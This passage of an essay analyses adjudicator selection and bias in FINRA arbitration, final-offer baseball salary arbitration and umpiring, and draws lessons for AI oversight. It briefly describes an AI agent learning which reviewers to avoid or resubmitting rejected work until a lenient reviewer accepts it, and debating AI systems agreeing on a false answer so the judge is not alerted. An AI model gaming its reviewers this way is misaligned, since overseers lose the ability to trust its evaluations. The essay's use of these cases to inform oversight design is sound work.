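FINRA hears no appeals, and its *Regulatory Notice 26-06* (2026) confirms that a losing party can challenge an award only by asking a court to set it aside. Courts can do so only on narrow grounds. One is partiality, which the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, whose members represent customers, describes in a letter to FINRA, *Improper Application of FINRA Rule 12407(a)* (2026). The party needs direct and definite evidence, such as a business connection that the arbitrator knew about and hid. An appearance of bias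 that might disqualify a judge is not enough.

The letter describes a dispute in which the brokerage firm Morgan Keegan objected to two of its three arbitrators because they had already ruled against it in very similar cases. FINRA kept them, and the panel ruled for the customer. A trial court threw out the award, but in 2014 a Tennessee appeal court restored it, saying that the firm's allegations of partiality were speculation.

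Arbitrators seldom explain their decisions either. They must give reasons if both sides ask, but FINRA counted only 74 such requests between 2009 and 2025, which produced 47 explained decisions. A court therefore has almost no way to notice an arbitrator who regularly awards customers a little less than other arbitrators would, though it can deal with one who hides a business partnership with one side.

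Win rates do not show whether arbitrators favour the industry. Of the 10,393 customer cases that closed between 2021 and 2025, 71 percent settled and 13 percent ended in an award. Customers won damages in 29 percent of those awards, or 43 percent counting only cases that reached a full hearing. These figures could reflect biased arbitrators, or firms that settle strong claims and contest weak ones.

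### Which arbitrators get the cases

Egan and colleagues got round this problem by comparing arbitrators with each other. They assembled about 5,000 disputes between customers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. The median claim was $240,000, and the average award was 53 percent of the claim. For each arbitrator, they estimated how much of a claim that person tended to award, relative to others who handled similar allegations in the same place and period.

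An arbitrator one standard deviation (roughly a typical distance from the average) friendlier to the industry awards 14 percentage points less of the claim, or $33,600 on the median claim. Features of the case explained 19 percent of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrator's identity raised this to 55 percent. Part of that increase comes from having many arbitrators with few cases each, since the figure still reached 37 percent when the researchers shuffled arbitrators among cases at random. The 14-point estimate is already corrected for this kind of noise.

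In 536 disputes, Egan and colleagues could see the full random list of arbitrators sent to the parties. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 percent more likely to be selected than those who gave above-average awards. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, customers would strike those who favor firms, firms would strike those who favor customers, and neither leaning would help an arbitrator get work.

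Firms' greater experience is the most likely reason. In a summary of an earlier version of the paper, Egan and colleagues reported that the average firm had taken part in roughly 100 cases, while most customers go through arbitration at most once. Firms reportedly keep internal lists of whom to strike. Customers receive a report on each candidate's earlier cases, and FINRA publishes every award, so a determined customer could in principle work out the same rankings, but few would do this for a single dispute. Customers with lawyers who specialise in arbitration did get better arbitrators, whose usual awards were about 8 points higher than those of arbitrators in cases where the customer had no lawyer. Customers who find such lawyers may differ in other ways, though, so the lawyers may not explain the whole difference.

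Another possible explanation is that some arbitrators only look friendly to industry because the parties pick them for weak claims. Comparing arbitrators on the same list addresses much of this concern, because they were all listed for the same claim. A rule change in 2007 provides a further test. It limited each side to striking four names from each list, where previously there had been no limit. If firms benefit from knowing whom to strike, the limit should have reduced their advantage, which did fall by more than half. The financial crisis began soon after the change and may have altered the mix of claims, but the researchers found no sign of a shift in the kinds of cases going to friendly and unfriendly arbitrators.

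### An example with three arbitrators

Suppose three arbitrators would award a customer 60, 50 and 40 percent of the same claim against a firm, and each side may strike one arbitrator. With no strikes and a computer picking the arbitrator at random, the award would average 50 percent. If both sides know what each arbitrator would award, the firm strikes the first, the customer strikes the third, and the award is always 50 percent.

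Now suppose that only the firm knows them. It strikes the 60 percent arbitrator, and the customer picks a name blindly. There are three equally likely results:

- The customer strikes the 40 percent arbitrator, and the award is 50 percent.
- The customer strikes the 50 percent arbitrator, and the award is 40 percent.
- The customer strikes the 60 percent arbitrator, whom the firm has struck too, and a random draw between the other two gives 45 percent on average.

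The expected award is (50 + 40 + 45) / 3 = 45 percent. On a $240,000 claim, the customer receives on average $12,000 less than a 50 percent award would give, even though every arbitrator would rule as they thought right.

Awards can fall further, because the most generous arbitrator now never gets a case. Suppose this arbitrator starts awarding 45 percent to earn fees. The firm then strikes the arbitrator who awards 50 percent instead, and the same calculation gives an expected award of 42.5 percent. A customer with an expert lawyer would strike the arbitrator who awards 40 percent and get 45 percent, which is still less than the 50 percent an informed customer could get before.

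### How the whole pool tilts

Comparing arbitrators with each other cannot reveal a shift of this kind, because if everyone awards five points less, the differences between them stay the same. To estimate it, Egan and colleagues built a model in which each arbitrator has a view of the fair award but can depart from it in order to get work:

expected payoff = chance of getting the case × (fee − cost per point × points away from the fair award)

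The "cost" is the arbitrator's discomfort, expressed in dollars, at giving an award they think unfair. The researchers set the fee at $1,200. They inferred a cost of $100 per percentage point because, at that value, arbitrators in the model responded to the 2007 rule change as strongly as real arbitrators, whose awards rose by about 5 points after it.

In the model, an informed firm uses its four strikes on the four most generous arbitrators in a list of ten, while the customer strikes at random. Each of the other six has a one-in-six chance of getting the case. An arbitrator near the cut-off can improve their chances by awarding slightly less. When others do the same, the cut-off falls, and arbitrators near it again have a reason to award less. This continues until they are too uncomfortable to lower their awards further.

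The researchers estimated from observed awards that arbitrators with no reason to please anyone would award an average of 61 percent of the claim, compared with 53 percent under the current system. On an average claim of about $750,000, that 8-point loss comes to $60,000. About 4.5 points, or 60 percent of the loss, arise because firms are better at striking arbitrators, so those who get cases award less than the pool as a whole. The other 3.5 points, or 40 percent, arise because arbitrators across the pool award less than they themselves think fair.

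The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The finding about who gets the cases comes fairly directly from the data, but the $60,000 depends on the model. The model assumes that customers know nothing about arbitrators, though some hire specialists who know a good deal. It also leaves out the ranking stage, which gives an informed firm a second chance to influence the choice. Its standard of comparison is the arbitrators' own sense of fairness, which may be mistaken. Giving the fee 50% less or 50% more weight led to similar conclusions, but the earlier version of the paper, which used different data, put the loss at 5 points and $40,000.

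### Why better pay and more choice could backfire

In this model, raising fees to attract better people leads arbitrators to shade awards further. An arbitrator earns $1,200 a case, and each percentage point of shading causes discomfort equivalent to losing $100, so shading an award by 12 points cancels out the fee. Doubling the fee raises that limit to 24 points and makes each extra case worth more, so arbitrators try harder to avoid the firm's strikes. The table shows the model's predictions for this and other changes, in percentage points of the claim.

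| Change to the system | Effect on the average award |
|---|---|
| Arbitrators assigned without the parties' input | +8 |
| All customers as well informed as firms | about +7 |
| Fee doubled | −6 |
| Fee cut by a quarter | about +1 |
| Six strikes instead of four, from a list of ten | −6 |
| List of 15 instead of ten, with four strikes | +3.7 |
| List of 15 with six strikes | −0.7 |

More strikes let the firm remove more of the generous arbitrators, but a longer list makes it harder to remove them all. The two effects roughly cancel under the combination in the last row, which FINRA introduced for public arbitrators in 2017.

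These predictions bear on FINRA's current decisions. In its 2026 notice, FINRA said it was reviewing whether to raise arbitrators' pay, and asked whether to lengthen the lists and allow proportionally more strikes. In an August rule filing, FINRA (2026) proposed giving parties fresh lists to strike and rank when the first ones fail to fill a panel, instead of making them accept an arbitrator drawn at random. FINRA argues that giving parties more say will protect investors. If Egan and colleagues are right, it will mainly benefit whichever side knows more about the listed arbitrators. The effect of this proposal would be small, though, because parties had to accept a randomly drawn arbitrator in only 1 percent of appointments between 2020 and 2025.

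A broker can ask FINRA arbitrators to erase a customer's complaint from the broker's public record. For some of these requests, FINRA already doesn't let the parties choose the arbitrators. A computer picks three specially trained arbitrators at random, and the broker may not strike any of them.

PIABA complains in its letter that firms can get extra strikes because FINRA has repeatedly removed arbitrators for bias merely for having decided an earlier case about the same broker or investment. Such a practice would mostly help large firms, which appear in arbitration repeatedly, and arbitrators would learn that they lose future work by awarding damages. PIABA gives no count of these removals in the letter, and its members represent one side. But the incentive it describes is the same one that tilts the pool in the model.

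### When both sides know the arbitrators

Earlier research was much more favourable to letting parties choose. Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues argued in *An experimental comparison of dispute rates in alternative arbitration systems* (1992) that parties will eliminate any arbitrator known to favour the other side. Arbitrators who want work therefore have a reason to become "statistically exchangeable", meaning that it makes little difference which of them hears the case. Several studies from the 1980s supported this idea, mostly using disputes between unions and employers. In some of these disputes, the arbitrator had to pick one side's final offer.

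Unions and employers both return to arbitration year after year, so both can learn how each arbitrator rules. Egan and colleagues accept the argument for such disputes, and their model gives the same result. In the model, when customers are as well informed as firms, the selection rules that harm uninformed customers produce fair and predictable awards. Only the middle two arbitrators on a list of ten remain after both sides strike names, so arbitrators compete to be in the middle. The average award is about 60 percent, and awards vary 68 percent less than the arbitrators' own views do.

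Exchangeable arbitrators are not necessarily fair, however. In the model, if arbitrators care only about fees and only the firm is informed, each tries to be slightly friendlier to industry than the others, until all of them give the lowest possible award. Agreement among adjudicators is therefore reassuring only if both sides exerted the pressure that produced it.

### Loyalty to the party that appoints

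In much international arbitration, each side appoints its own arbitrator. These arbitrators tend to side with whoever appointed them, but it is hard to tell from past cases whether the party chose someone who already agreed with it or the appointment itself created a sense of loyalty. *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (Puig and Strezhnev, 2017) separated the two explanations with an experiment.

Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* reports an experiment in which 266 professional arbitrators read a short account of an invented dispute and were asked how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration. Some participants, chosen at random, read that one of the parties had appointed them. The others read that they had a blind appointment, in which the arbitrator does not know which side made the choice. No party had actually picked anyone for their opinions,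 so a difference between the groups could only come from loyalty. Those with a party appointment were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side bear the costs.

This is a large effect for one sentence in a hypothetical case, with no fee or future work at stake. It may be smaller on questions where arbitrators have less discretion than they do over costs, and the experiment did not test how a panel of three would decide. Hiding from arbitrators which party appointed them could reduce their loyalty to that party, at least until they guessed from the arguments, but a party could still pick someone who already agreed with it.

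FINRA's arbitrators have no single appointer to be loyal to, because both sides' rankings determine who sits on the panel. The tilt in securities awards can arise without such loyalty, as long as one party knows which candidates to strike.

### Choosing judges for AI systems

One side can capture adjudicators without bribing them if it knows them better than the other side does and can influence which of them decides. A firm that strikes generous arbitrators from the list is following the rules, and an arbitrator who awards a few points less may hardly notice doing so. No single award would look suspicious. Egan and colleagues found the pattern only because they had thousands of awards with the arbitrators' names and, for some cases, the names of the candidates the parties had passed over.

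An AI agent that submits work for review thousands of times resembles the brokerage firm. If it can pick among reviewers, or resubmit rejected work until a different reviewer accepts it, it can learn which reviewers to avoid. As with judge hacking, it would not need to plan this. The developer can influence review in the same way by rehiring the contractors who approve the most work, or by keeping the judge model that makes a training run look successful. AI companies that choose their own outside assessors raise the same concern.

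The simplest protection is to assign judges at random, give neither the AI system nor the team behind it the right to strike judges, and pay judges the same whatever they decide. However, by the model's estimate, awards are about 24 percent less spread out under the current arbitration system than they would be under random assignment. Decisions in an oversight scheme that assigned single judges at random would likewise depend more on which judge was assigned. Using several judges for important decisions would reduce this problem.

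Letting both debaters strike judges would be a mistake, even if debate seems safe from this kind of capture because two copies of the same model know the judges equally well. The arbitrator in the middle is a sensible compromise when the dispute is over money. But when it is over a fact, the debater with the true answer would strike the careless judges and the debater with the false answer would strike the careful ones, leaving a judge of middling accuracy.

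The comparison also fails for an AI judge whose weights stay fixed during training. Such a judge does not adjust its verdicts to get more work, so the 40 percent of the loss that comes from a tilting pool has no direct counterpart unless the developer keeps replacing or retraining judges. Human reviewers on short contracts are much closer to the arbitrators. But an oversight scheme can include test questions with known answers, which could show a developer that the whole pool of reviewers had become too lenient. FINRA cannot insert a dispute whose correct award it already knows.

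## Arbitrators who must pick one of two offers

An arbitration scheme can limit what the arbitrator may award instead of controlling who arbitrates. In final-offer arbitration, each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two unchanged. Major League Baseball uses this rule for players who usually have three to six years of service and cannot yet sign with other teams. The league's guide, *Salary Arbitration and Arbitration Eligibility*, explains that most of these players agree on a contract in the week before the two sides must exchange figures. The rest can keep negotiating until a hearing, usually in February.

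A baseball salary arbitration hearing is much like a debate before a judge. The player's representative speaks for an hour, the team speaks for an hour, and each side then has 30 minutes for rebuttal (Axios, *How MLB salary arbitration works*, 2021). Three arbitrators choose one of the two offers within a day or two and give no reasons. In professional hockey, arbitrators may choose any salary between the two offers and must explain their choice in writing (Dorsino, 2022).

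### Splitting the difference

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can award any amount. Critics suspected that arbitrators split the difference, which would reward extreme demands. Suppose a player and a team disagree about salary, and the arbitrator thinks $1 million is fair but awards the average of that figure and the midpoint between the two demands. If the player asks for $1.2 million and the team offers $800,000, the award is $1 million. If the player asks for $1.6 million instead, the midpoint rises to $1.2 million and the award to $1.1 million. The team has the same reason to offer less, so the two sides move apart and become less likely to settle.

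*Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?* (Stevens, 1966) proposed final-offer arbitration as the remedy. If the arbitrator cannot compromise, an extreme demand will probably lose outright. That risk was supposed to bring the offers closer together or, better still, persuade the parties to settle without a hearing.

### How far apart the offers end up

*An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration* (Farber, 1980) and *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) work out what the parties should offer under this rule. In their models, the arbitrator has a figure they consider fair and picks the offer closer to it. Neither party knows the figure, but both know how likely each possible value is.

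Call the team's offer t, the player's request p and the midpoint between them M. Let F(x) be the probability that the fair figure is below x, and let f(x) be its density, which measures how much probability is concentrated around x. The team wins if the fair figure is below M, so:

expected salary = t × F(M) + p × (1 − F(M))

The player wants this to be as high as possible, and the team wants it as low as possible. If the player asks for one more dollar, they gain a dollar whenever they win. But the midpoint also rises by 50 cents, which slightly lowers their chance of winning, and losing costs them the whole gap between the offers. At the player's best request, the gain equals the loss. The same reasoning applies to the team:

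player: 1 − F(M) = ½ × (p − t) × f(M)

team: F(M) = ½ × (p − t) × f(M)

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(M) must equal 1 − F(M), which makes both ½. The midpoint therefore falls at m, the median of the possible fair figures, and each side wins half the time. Putting ½ into either equation gives the gap between the offers:

p − t = 1 / f(m)

For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, f(m) is 1 / (σ√(2π)). The gap is therefore σ√(2π), or about 2.5 standard deviations.

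If the median is $1 million and the standard deviation is $100,000, the team offers about $875,000 and the player asks for about $1,125,000, a gap of about $251,000. Asking for another $10,000 would bring the player that sum half the time, a gain worth $5,000 on average. It would also lower the player's chance of winning the $251,000 gap by about 2 percentage points, a loss of about $5,000. The gain and loss cancel, so the player has no reason to change the offer.

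With a standard deviation of $200,000, the gap doubles to about $501,000. The parties make more extreme offers when the arbitrator is less predictable, because a small exaggeration then has less effect on who wins. If they knew the fair figure exactly, they would agree on it.

Having to pick one offer also makes awards less accurate by the arbitrator's own standard. In the $100,000 example, the fair figure lies between the two offers 79 percent of the time, and the award differs from it by about $66,000 on average. Samuelson (1991) likewise finds outcomes only "crudely responsive" to the merits in a model where each side has private information about the case.

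These results depend on how the parties and the arbitrator behave. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015) reviews later models in which optimistic parties make offers that are further apart and parties who dislike risk make less extreme offers. *Response to "Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration"* argues that the rule works very well under a different model of the arbitrator.

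Changing the rule could also bring the offers together. *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* analyses a combined version, in which the arbitrator picks the nearer offer if the fair figure lies between the two and otherwise imposes the fair figure itself. A player then has no need to ask for a very high salary in case the arbitrator is generous, because an arbitrator whose fair figure is above both offers will award that figure. If the distribution of the fair figure is symmetric with a single peak, both offers converge on the median.

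### Police pay in New Jersey

Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, tested the theory on police pay disputes in New Jersey, where police may not strike. Under a 1977 law, a union and a town that could not agree went to conventional arbitration if both wanted it and to final-offer arbitration otherwise. The same panel of arbitrators handled both types of cases, so the researchers could use the conventional awards to measure what these arbitrators thought fair. Pay figures in the table are percentage increases in total compensation.

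| | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average employer offer | 5.01 | 6.51 | 5.70 |
| Average union offer | 7.14 | 8.29 | 8.54 |
| Average final-offer award | 6.63 | 7.57 | 8.10 |
| Average conventional award | 6.55 | 8.59 | 8.26 |
| Final-offer cases won by the union (%) | 68 | 65 | 73 |
| Number of final-offer cases | 123 | 92 | 109 |
| Number of conventional cases | 47 | 20 | 32 |

The unions won about two-thirds to three-quarters of the final-offer cases, which made some people doubt the arbitrators' impartiality. Ashenfelter and Bloom attributed the wins to the unions' modest offers. In 1980, the average union offer was only 0.3 points above the average conventional award, while the average employer offer was 2.6 points below it. The midpoint between the two average offers was 7.12 percent, and most arbitrators thought a larger raise was fair, which put them closer to the union's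 offer. If the raises they thought fair were spread like the conventional awards, with a standard deviation of 2.14 points, employers should have won about 30 percent of the time, and they won 27 percent.

Ashenfelter and Bloom's case-by-case analysis supported the same explanation for 1979 and 1980. The explanation did not fit 1978, when unions that asked for more were more likely to win. They suspect the cause was early confusion over whether a legal limit on town spending applied to police pay.

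They also conclude that the unions' caution cost them money but made awards more predictable. The evidence for predictability is stronger. Final-offer awards varied much less than conventional ones in all three years, but they were clearly lower only in 1979, when there were just 20 conventional cases for comparison.

The predicted gap fits less well. With a standard deviation of about 2 points, the formula predicts a gap of 5 points between the offers, but the average gap was between 1.8 and 2.8. Part of the difference arises because some of the spread in awards reflected local conditions that both parties could see. After adjusting for local incomes, existing salaries, taxes and debt, Ashenfelter and Bloom estimated the remaining standard deviation in 1980 at about 1.1 points. That implies a gap of 2.7 points, close to the actual 2.8, but the same adjustment for 1979 still predicts a gap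 about twice the actual one. Unions' risk aversion may explain some of the rest.

The New Jersey figures also cast doubt on the complaint that led to final-offer arbitration, that conventional arbitrators split the difference between the parties' demands. In 1980, the arbitrators' choices between offers implied that they considered an average raise of 8.27 percent fair, almost exactly the average they awarded when free to name any figure. Ashenfelter and Bloom infer that conventional arbitrators mostly awarded what they thought fair, but they could not test this directly because they did not have the parties' demands in those cases. Even an award halfway between two demands would not prove that the arbitrator had split the difference, because the parties may have placed their demands on either side of the award they expected.

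In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, Farber and Bazerman (1984) had practising arbitrators decide 25 hypothetical cases. They found no substantial difference in the standards of fairness the arbitrators applied under the two rules. This supports the model's assumption that an arbitrator first forms a view of the fair figure and then picks the nearer offer.

### Whether the rule prevents disputes

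Stevens wanted more settlements, but the evidence that final-offer arbitration produces them is mixed. *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1987) reports that real parties settle much more often under final-offer than under conventional arbitration. But the places that use each rule may also differ in other ways. In New Jersey, the share of negotiations ending in either kind of arbitration fell from 49 percent in 1978 to 30 percent in 1980, perhaps because the parties were learning what arbitrators would accept.

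Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1992) removed such differences in the laboratory by drawing the arbitrator's fair figures from the same distribution under each rule. Final-offer arbitration produced at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. Disputes were less common when conventional awards varied more, which suggests that people settle to avoid uncertainty under either rule. The experiment is better evidence about the rule itself, although its bargainers had far less at stake than a union or a town.

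### Baseball hearings in 2026

Twelve players went to a hearing in 2026. theScore's *2026 Major League Baseball Salary Arbitration Winners and Losers* lists both sides' figures, and the median gap between them was $450,000. The gap was $250,000 in both Tyler Stephenson's and Calvin Faucher's cases, about what the formula predicts for a standard deviation of $100,000.

The pitcher Tarik Skubal asked for $32 million and the Detroit Tigers offered $19 million. This $13 million gap was the largest since the system began in 1974, theScore reported, and the team reportedly did not try to settle at the midpoint of $25.5 million. In the formula, a gap of that size corresponds to a standard deviation of about $5.2 million.

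The panel was probably unusually hard to predict. Arbitrators normally give particular attention to the contracts of players with similar service, but that restriction does not apply to players with at least five years in the league. Click2Houston's *Tarik Skubal wins salary arbitration case, will be paid record $32 million* (2026) reports that Skubal's agent could therefore point to another pitcher's average salary of $36.4 million. Skubal had earned $10.5 million the year before, and the previous record for an award at a hearing was $19.9 million. He won, so if the panel followed the usual rule of choosing the offer closer to the salary it considered fair, it thought a fair salary was above $25.5 million. That salary might have been $26 million, but the panel could not award it.

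Players won eight of the 12 hearings, but teams have won 362 hearings since 1974 and players 278, according to the Associated Press' *Marlins win arbitration hearing vs. pitcher Calvin Faucher*. As in New Jersey, we can't tell from either count whether the arbitrators are biased, because the side that makes more moderate offers should win more often. The rule may now change. *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout* (2026) reports that the league and the players' union failed to agree on a new labour contract, and that the league locked the players out on December 2, 2026.

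### Debaters with two positions

A debate judge must also choose between two positions. Suppose the employee from the earlier example asks two AI systems what share of test runs the revealing file name affected. One system benefits from a low answer and the other from a high one. Both expect the employee's estimate to be around 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The formula puts their answers 25 points apart, at about 7.5 and 32.5 percent, even if both systems' own best estimate is 20 percent. If they could predict the employee's estimate twice as precisely, the gap would halve. Making a judge more consistent can therefore make the debaters exaggerate less.

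This holds for systems with a stake in which answer the judge accepts. Debate training usually rewards a system only for winning, whereas a baseball player also cares how large the winning figure is. If both systems can choose their answers freely and are rewarded only for winning, each does best by giving the judge's median estimate, because an opponent slightly closer to the median would win more often. The answers then converge on what the judge already tends to believe. That is harmless if "fair" means whatever a reasonable arbitrator considers fair, but on a question of fact, both systems may repeat the judge's mistake.

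For questions about quantities, a developer could let the judge choose a figure between the two answers, as salary arbitrators in hockey can. Fluet and Gabuthy (2014), in *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, compared this conventional rule with the final-offer rule in a model where informed parties spend money to mislead the arbitrator. The parties spend less under the final-offer rule, but the awards are less accurate, so conventional arbitration is better when accuracy is very valuable, as it usually is in oversight. However, the arbitrator in their model knows how much the parties are likely to exaggerate and corrects for it, which a judge much weaker than the debaters may not be able to do.

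Developers must also decide whether a judge should accept or reject a long answer as a whole. Stevens warned that a choice between two complete packages could leave the arbitrator with two unworkable options. Powers is more favourable to packages because, in his model, they bring the offers closer together. For two pay issues with standard deviations of $100,000 each and a correlation of 0.5, the offers on each issue are about $217,000 apart under the package rule and $251,000 apart if the arbitrator decides each issue separately. The gap is smaller under the package rule because exaggerating on one issue also puts the other at risk. By the same logic, a judge who might reject a whole research paper for one inflated claim gives its author a reason to be careful throughout, but accepting the paper also means accepting any errors left in it.

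The comparison with salary arbitration is weakest for claims that are either true or false. Any salary between two reasonable offers is workable, but the model under test either noticed the file name or did not, so a verdict halfway between would be meaningless. Making the judge pick one answer does no harm if one debater is right, but if both are wrong, for example because each blames a different harmless feature of the test, the judge needs to be able to reject both.

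Settlement also means something different in oversight. A union and a town that agree on a raise have solved their problem, since they are the ones who must live with the raise. When two AI systems agree on a false answer, they have only removed the disagreement that might have alerted the judge, as happened in the agreement trap that Jiang and colleagues described.

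## Baseball umpires and the 2026 challenge system

The umpire behind home plate is one of the few final adjudicators whose accuracy researchers can know, because cameras can measure where a pitch went, whereas there is no such measure of a pitcher's fair salary.

When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire calls it a strike if he or she judges that it passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate, and a ball otherwise. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. One umpire makes about 150 of these calls in a game alone, unlike figure skating judges, who work as a panel. The Arizona Daily Star (2026) notes that for more than a century nobody could overrule the umpire on the strike zone.

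According to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, umpires made 92.83 percent of ball-strike calls correctly in 2025, a record, and got about 10.9 wrong per game. Someone who called every pitch a ball would have been right 68 percent of the time. Most of the errors were on close pitches. Umpires were right on 82.2 percent of pitches within a baseball's width of the zone's edge and 99.73 percent of the rest.

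### Errors with a pattern

Several studies have found that umpires call pitches in the same place differently depending on things that should not matter. This suggests that their errors are not just random mistakes from trouble seeing close pitches.

Umpires' ball and strike calls depend partly on the count, the number of balls and strikes the batter already has. Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does It Take to Call a Strike?*, found that umpires avoid calls that end the batter's turn. When the batter had two strikes, the chance of a called strike fell by as much as 19 percentage points in the corners of the zone. They estimated that the average umpire had to be 64 percent sure of a third strike to call it half the time, while an unbiased umpire would need to be only 50 percent sure.

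A later paper by the same researchers, *Bayesian Instinct*, is more favorable to umpires. Pitchers aim for the zone more often in some counts than in others, so an umpire who did not see the pitch clearly can guess better by considering the count. This makes calls more accurate on average, but umpires then call identical pitches differently depending on the count. An employee who trusts a research paper because the agent's earlier papers were sound makes a similar tradeoff, and is most likely to be wrong about the rare bad paper.

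Umpires' calls also depend on their previous call. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) examined about 1.5 million calls from 2008 to 2012. For pitches in the same location, umpires were roughly 1 to 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call had been a strike. The effect was more than twice as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone, and it grew after two strikes in a row. The likely cause is that people expect random sequences to alternate more than they do, so a long run of strikes feels wrong. The researchers could not fully rule out that a pitch simply looks worse straight after a good one.

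They found the same pattern in decisions that no camera could check. American immigration judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had just granted it to the previous applicant. Loan officers in an experiment also leaned towards the opposite of their last decision, but less so when the researchers paid them more for accuracy.

Reputation also affects calls. *Seeing Stars* (Kim and King, 2014) compared pitchers chosen for five All-Star games, an annual honour for the best players, with pitchers never chosen. Umpires were about 16 percent more likely to give the five-time All-Stars a strike on a pitch that missed the zone.

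All of these are systematic errors, so a vote of three umpires would probably not remove them.

### Favouritism and monitoring

*Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) examined about 3.5 million pitches from 2004 to 2008 and found that umpires called slightly more strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, with an overall difference well under one percentage point. During those years the league used cameras to grade umpires in about a third of its ballparks. Umpires work in many parks, so the researchers could compare calls made with and without monitoring. The favouritism appeared mainly in parks without the cameras, and it was weaker in front of large crowds and on calls that could end the batter's turn.

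Pitchers seemed to adapt when they could expect an unfavourable umpire by throwing more pitches over the middle of the plate, where the umpire has little discretion but the batter has an easier target. A study that looked only at wrong calls would miss this part of the harm.

Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2015) dispute the finding in *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*. They studied more seasons and found that the result depended on how they set up the analysis. Few umpires came from minority groups, so much of the comparison rests on a handful of people, and the early seasons lack precise pitch locations. The claim that monitoring removed ethnic favouritism is therefore plausible but not well established.

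There is better evidence that umpires respond to how the league grades them. FanGraphs reports that in 2025 the league reduced the margin of error it allowed umpires around the edges of the strike zone, and umpires began calling more balls. Their accuracy improved on pitches outside the zone, especially just above it, but fell by 1.7 percentage points on pitches inside it. Overall accuracy still rose because about two-thirds of the calls are on pitches outside the zone. A developer who grades human reviewers on test papers could cause the same shift. If most of the papers contain a planted flaw, reviewers will learn to reject whenever they are unsure.

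### Crowds and football referees

Football referees decide how much time to add at the end of a match for stoppages. Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005), in *Favoritism Under Social Pressure*, examined 750 matches in Spain's top division. Referees added about three minutes on average, but about four when the home team was losing by one goal and only two when it was winning by one. The difference disappeared when the margin was wider and a few extra minutes could hardly matter.

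Referees gain nothing directly when the home team wins, so the researchers attribute the bias to crowd pressure. But home teams differ from visitors in other ways. To isolate the effect of noise, Nevill, Balmer and Williams (2002) showed 40 qualified referees a recording of 47 tackles. Those who heard the crowd called 15.5 percent fewer fouls against the home team than those who watched in silence.

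Because of the pandemic, leagues finished their 2019–20 seasons in empty stadiums, which allowed a test in real matches. Bryson, Dolton and colleagues (2021) compared matches with and without spectators in 17 countries. Without a crowd, referees gave visiting teams fewer yellow cards, by about a third of a card per match. Visiting players may also have behaved better when nobody was jeering at them, so the cards alone don't prove that referees changed, but the result agrees with the laboratory study.

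Like crowd noise, "framing" manipulates umpires, but it takes more skill. Porat-Gibsh (2026), in *The Baseball Playoffs are Here. Which Catchers Just Lost Their Secret Weapon?*, describes how a catcher receives a pitch just outside the strike zone and moves the glove slightly to make the pitch look like a strike. Teams valued catchers for this skill for decades, and it worked even on experienced umpires who knew that catchers did it.

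### How a challenge works

Major League Baseball could have let cameras make every call. For the 2026 season it chose a compromise, the Automated Ball-Strike system, in which the umpire still calls each pitch but players can appeal some of the calls to the cameras. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, on the league's statistics site, sets out the rules:

- Only the batter, the pitcher or the catcher may challenge a call, without help from managers or teammates.
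- Each team starts with two challenges. It keeps a challenge that succeeds and loses one that fails.
- A team with no challenges left receives one at the start of each extra inning.

In one of the site's examples, Enmanuel De Jesus threw a pitch to Fernando Tatis Jr., who already had two strikes. The pitch clipped the edge of the zone, where umpires call a strike 46 percent of the time. The umpire called a ball, the catcher challenged, and the cameras showed a strike, so Tatis was out. A challenge takes about 15 to 20 seconds, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*.

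The league also had to define the strike zone exactly. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026) explains that before 2026, the edge of the zone varied between umpires and even within a game, and it was unclear whether the zone was a flat window or a solid shape. The new zone is a flat rectangle, 17 inches wide, above the middle of the plate. It runs from 27 percent to 53.5 percent of the batter's height, or about 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground for a six-foot batter.

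China Daily's *Seeing things differently* (2026) reports that the 12 cameras locate a pitch only to within about one-sixth of an inch. Umpire Scorecards found no sign that the league allows for any margin of error, so the closest challenges partly depend on chance. Players accept the result anyway, because the error favours neither team and nobody can influence it.

### Results of the first season

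Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game, and won 5,686 of them, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Blum (2026), in *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*, gives figures for the 25 games in the first two rounds of the playoffs.

| | Regular season | First two playoff rounds |
|---|---|---|
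| Challenges per game | 4.35 | 4.8 |
| All challenges won (%) | 54 | 59 |
| Won by batters (%) | 49 | 57 |
| Won by catchers (%) | 59 | |
| Won by pitchers (%) | 40 | |

Catchers have the best view of the pitch. Pitchers are 50 feet or more away and often still moving when the ball arrives, so they rarely challenge. CBS Sports adds that batters sometimes challenge out of frustration. The playoff improvement may be luck, since it is based on 121 challenges, only 51 of them by batters.

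### Why 54 percent is not the error rate

Players contest only about 3 percent of calls, and they choose the ones they think they can win, so these figures don't show that umpires are wrong more than half the time. If players could see every pitch perfectly, they would win every challenge, even against an umpire who made only one mistake a month.

They also weigh what a call is worth. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* gives a formula for how sure a player should be before challenging. It treats losing a challenge as costing a team about 0.2 runs, because the team may need that challenge later. If reversing the call would gain r runs, a challenge is worthwhile when the player's chance p of being right satisfies:

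p × r > (1 − p) × 0.2

which rearranges to:

p > 0.2 / (0.2 + r)

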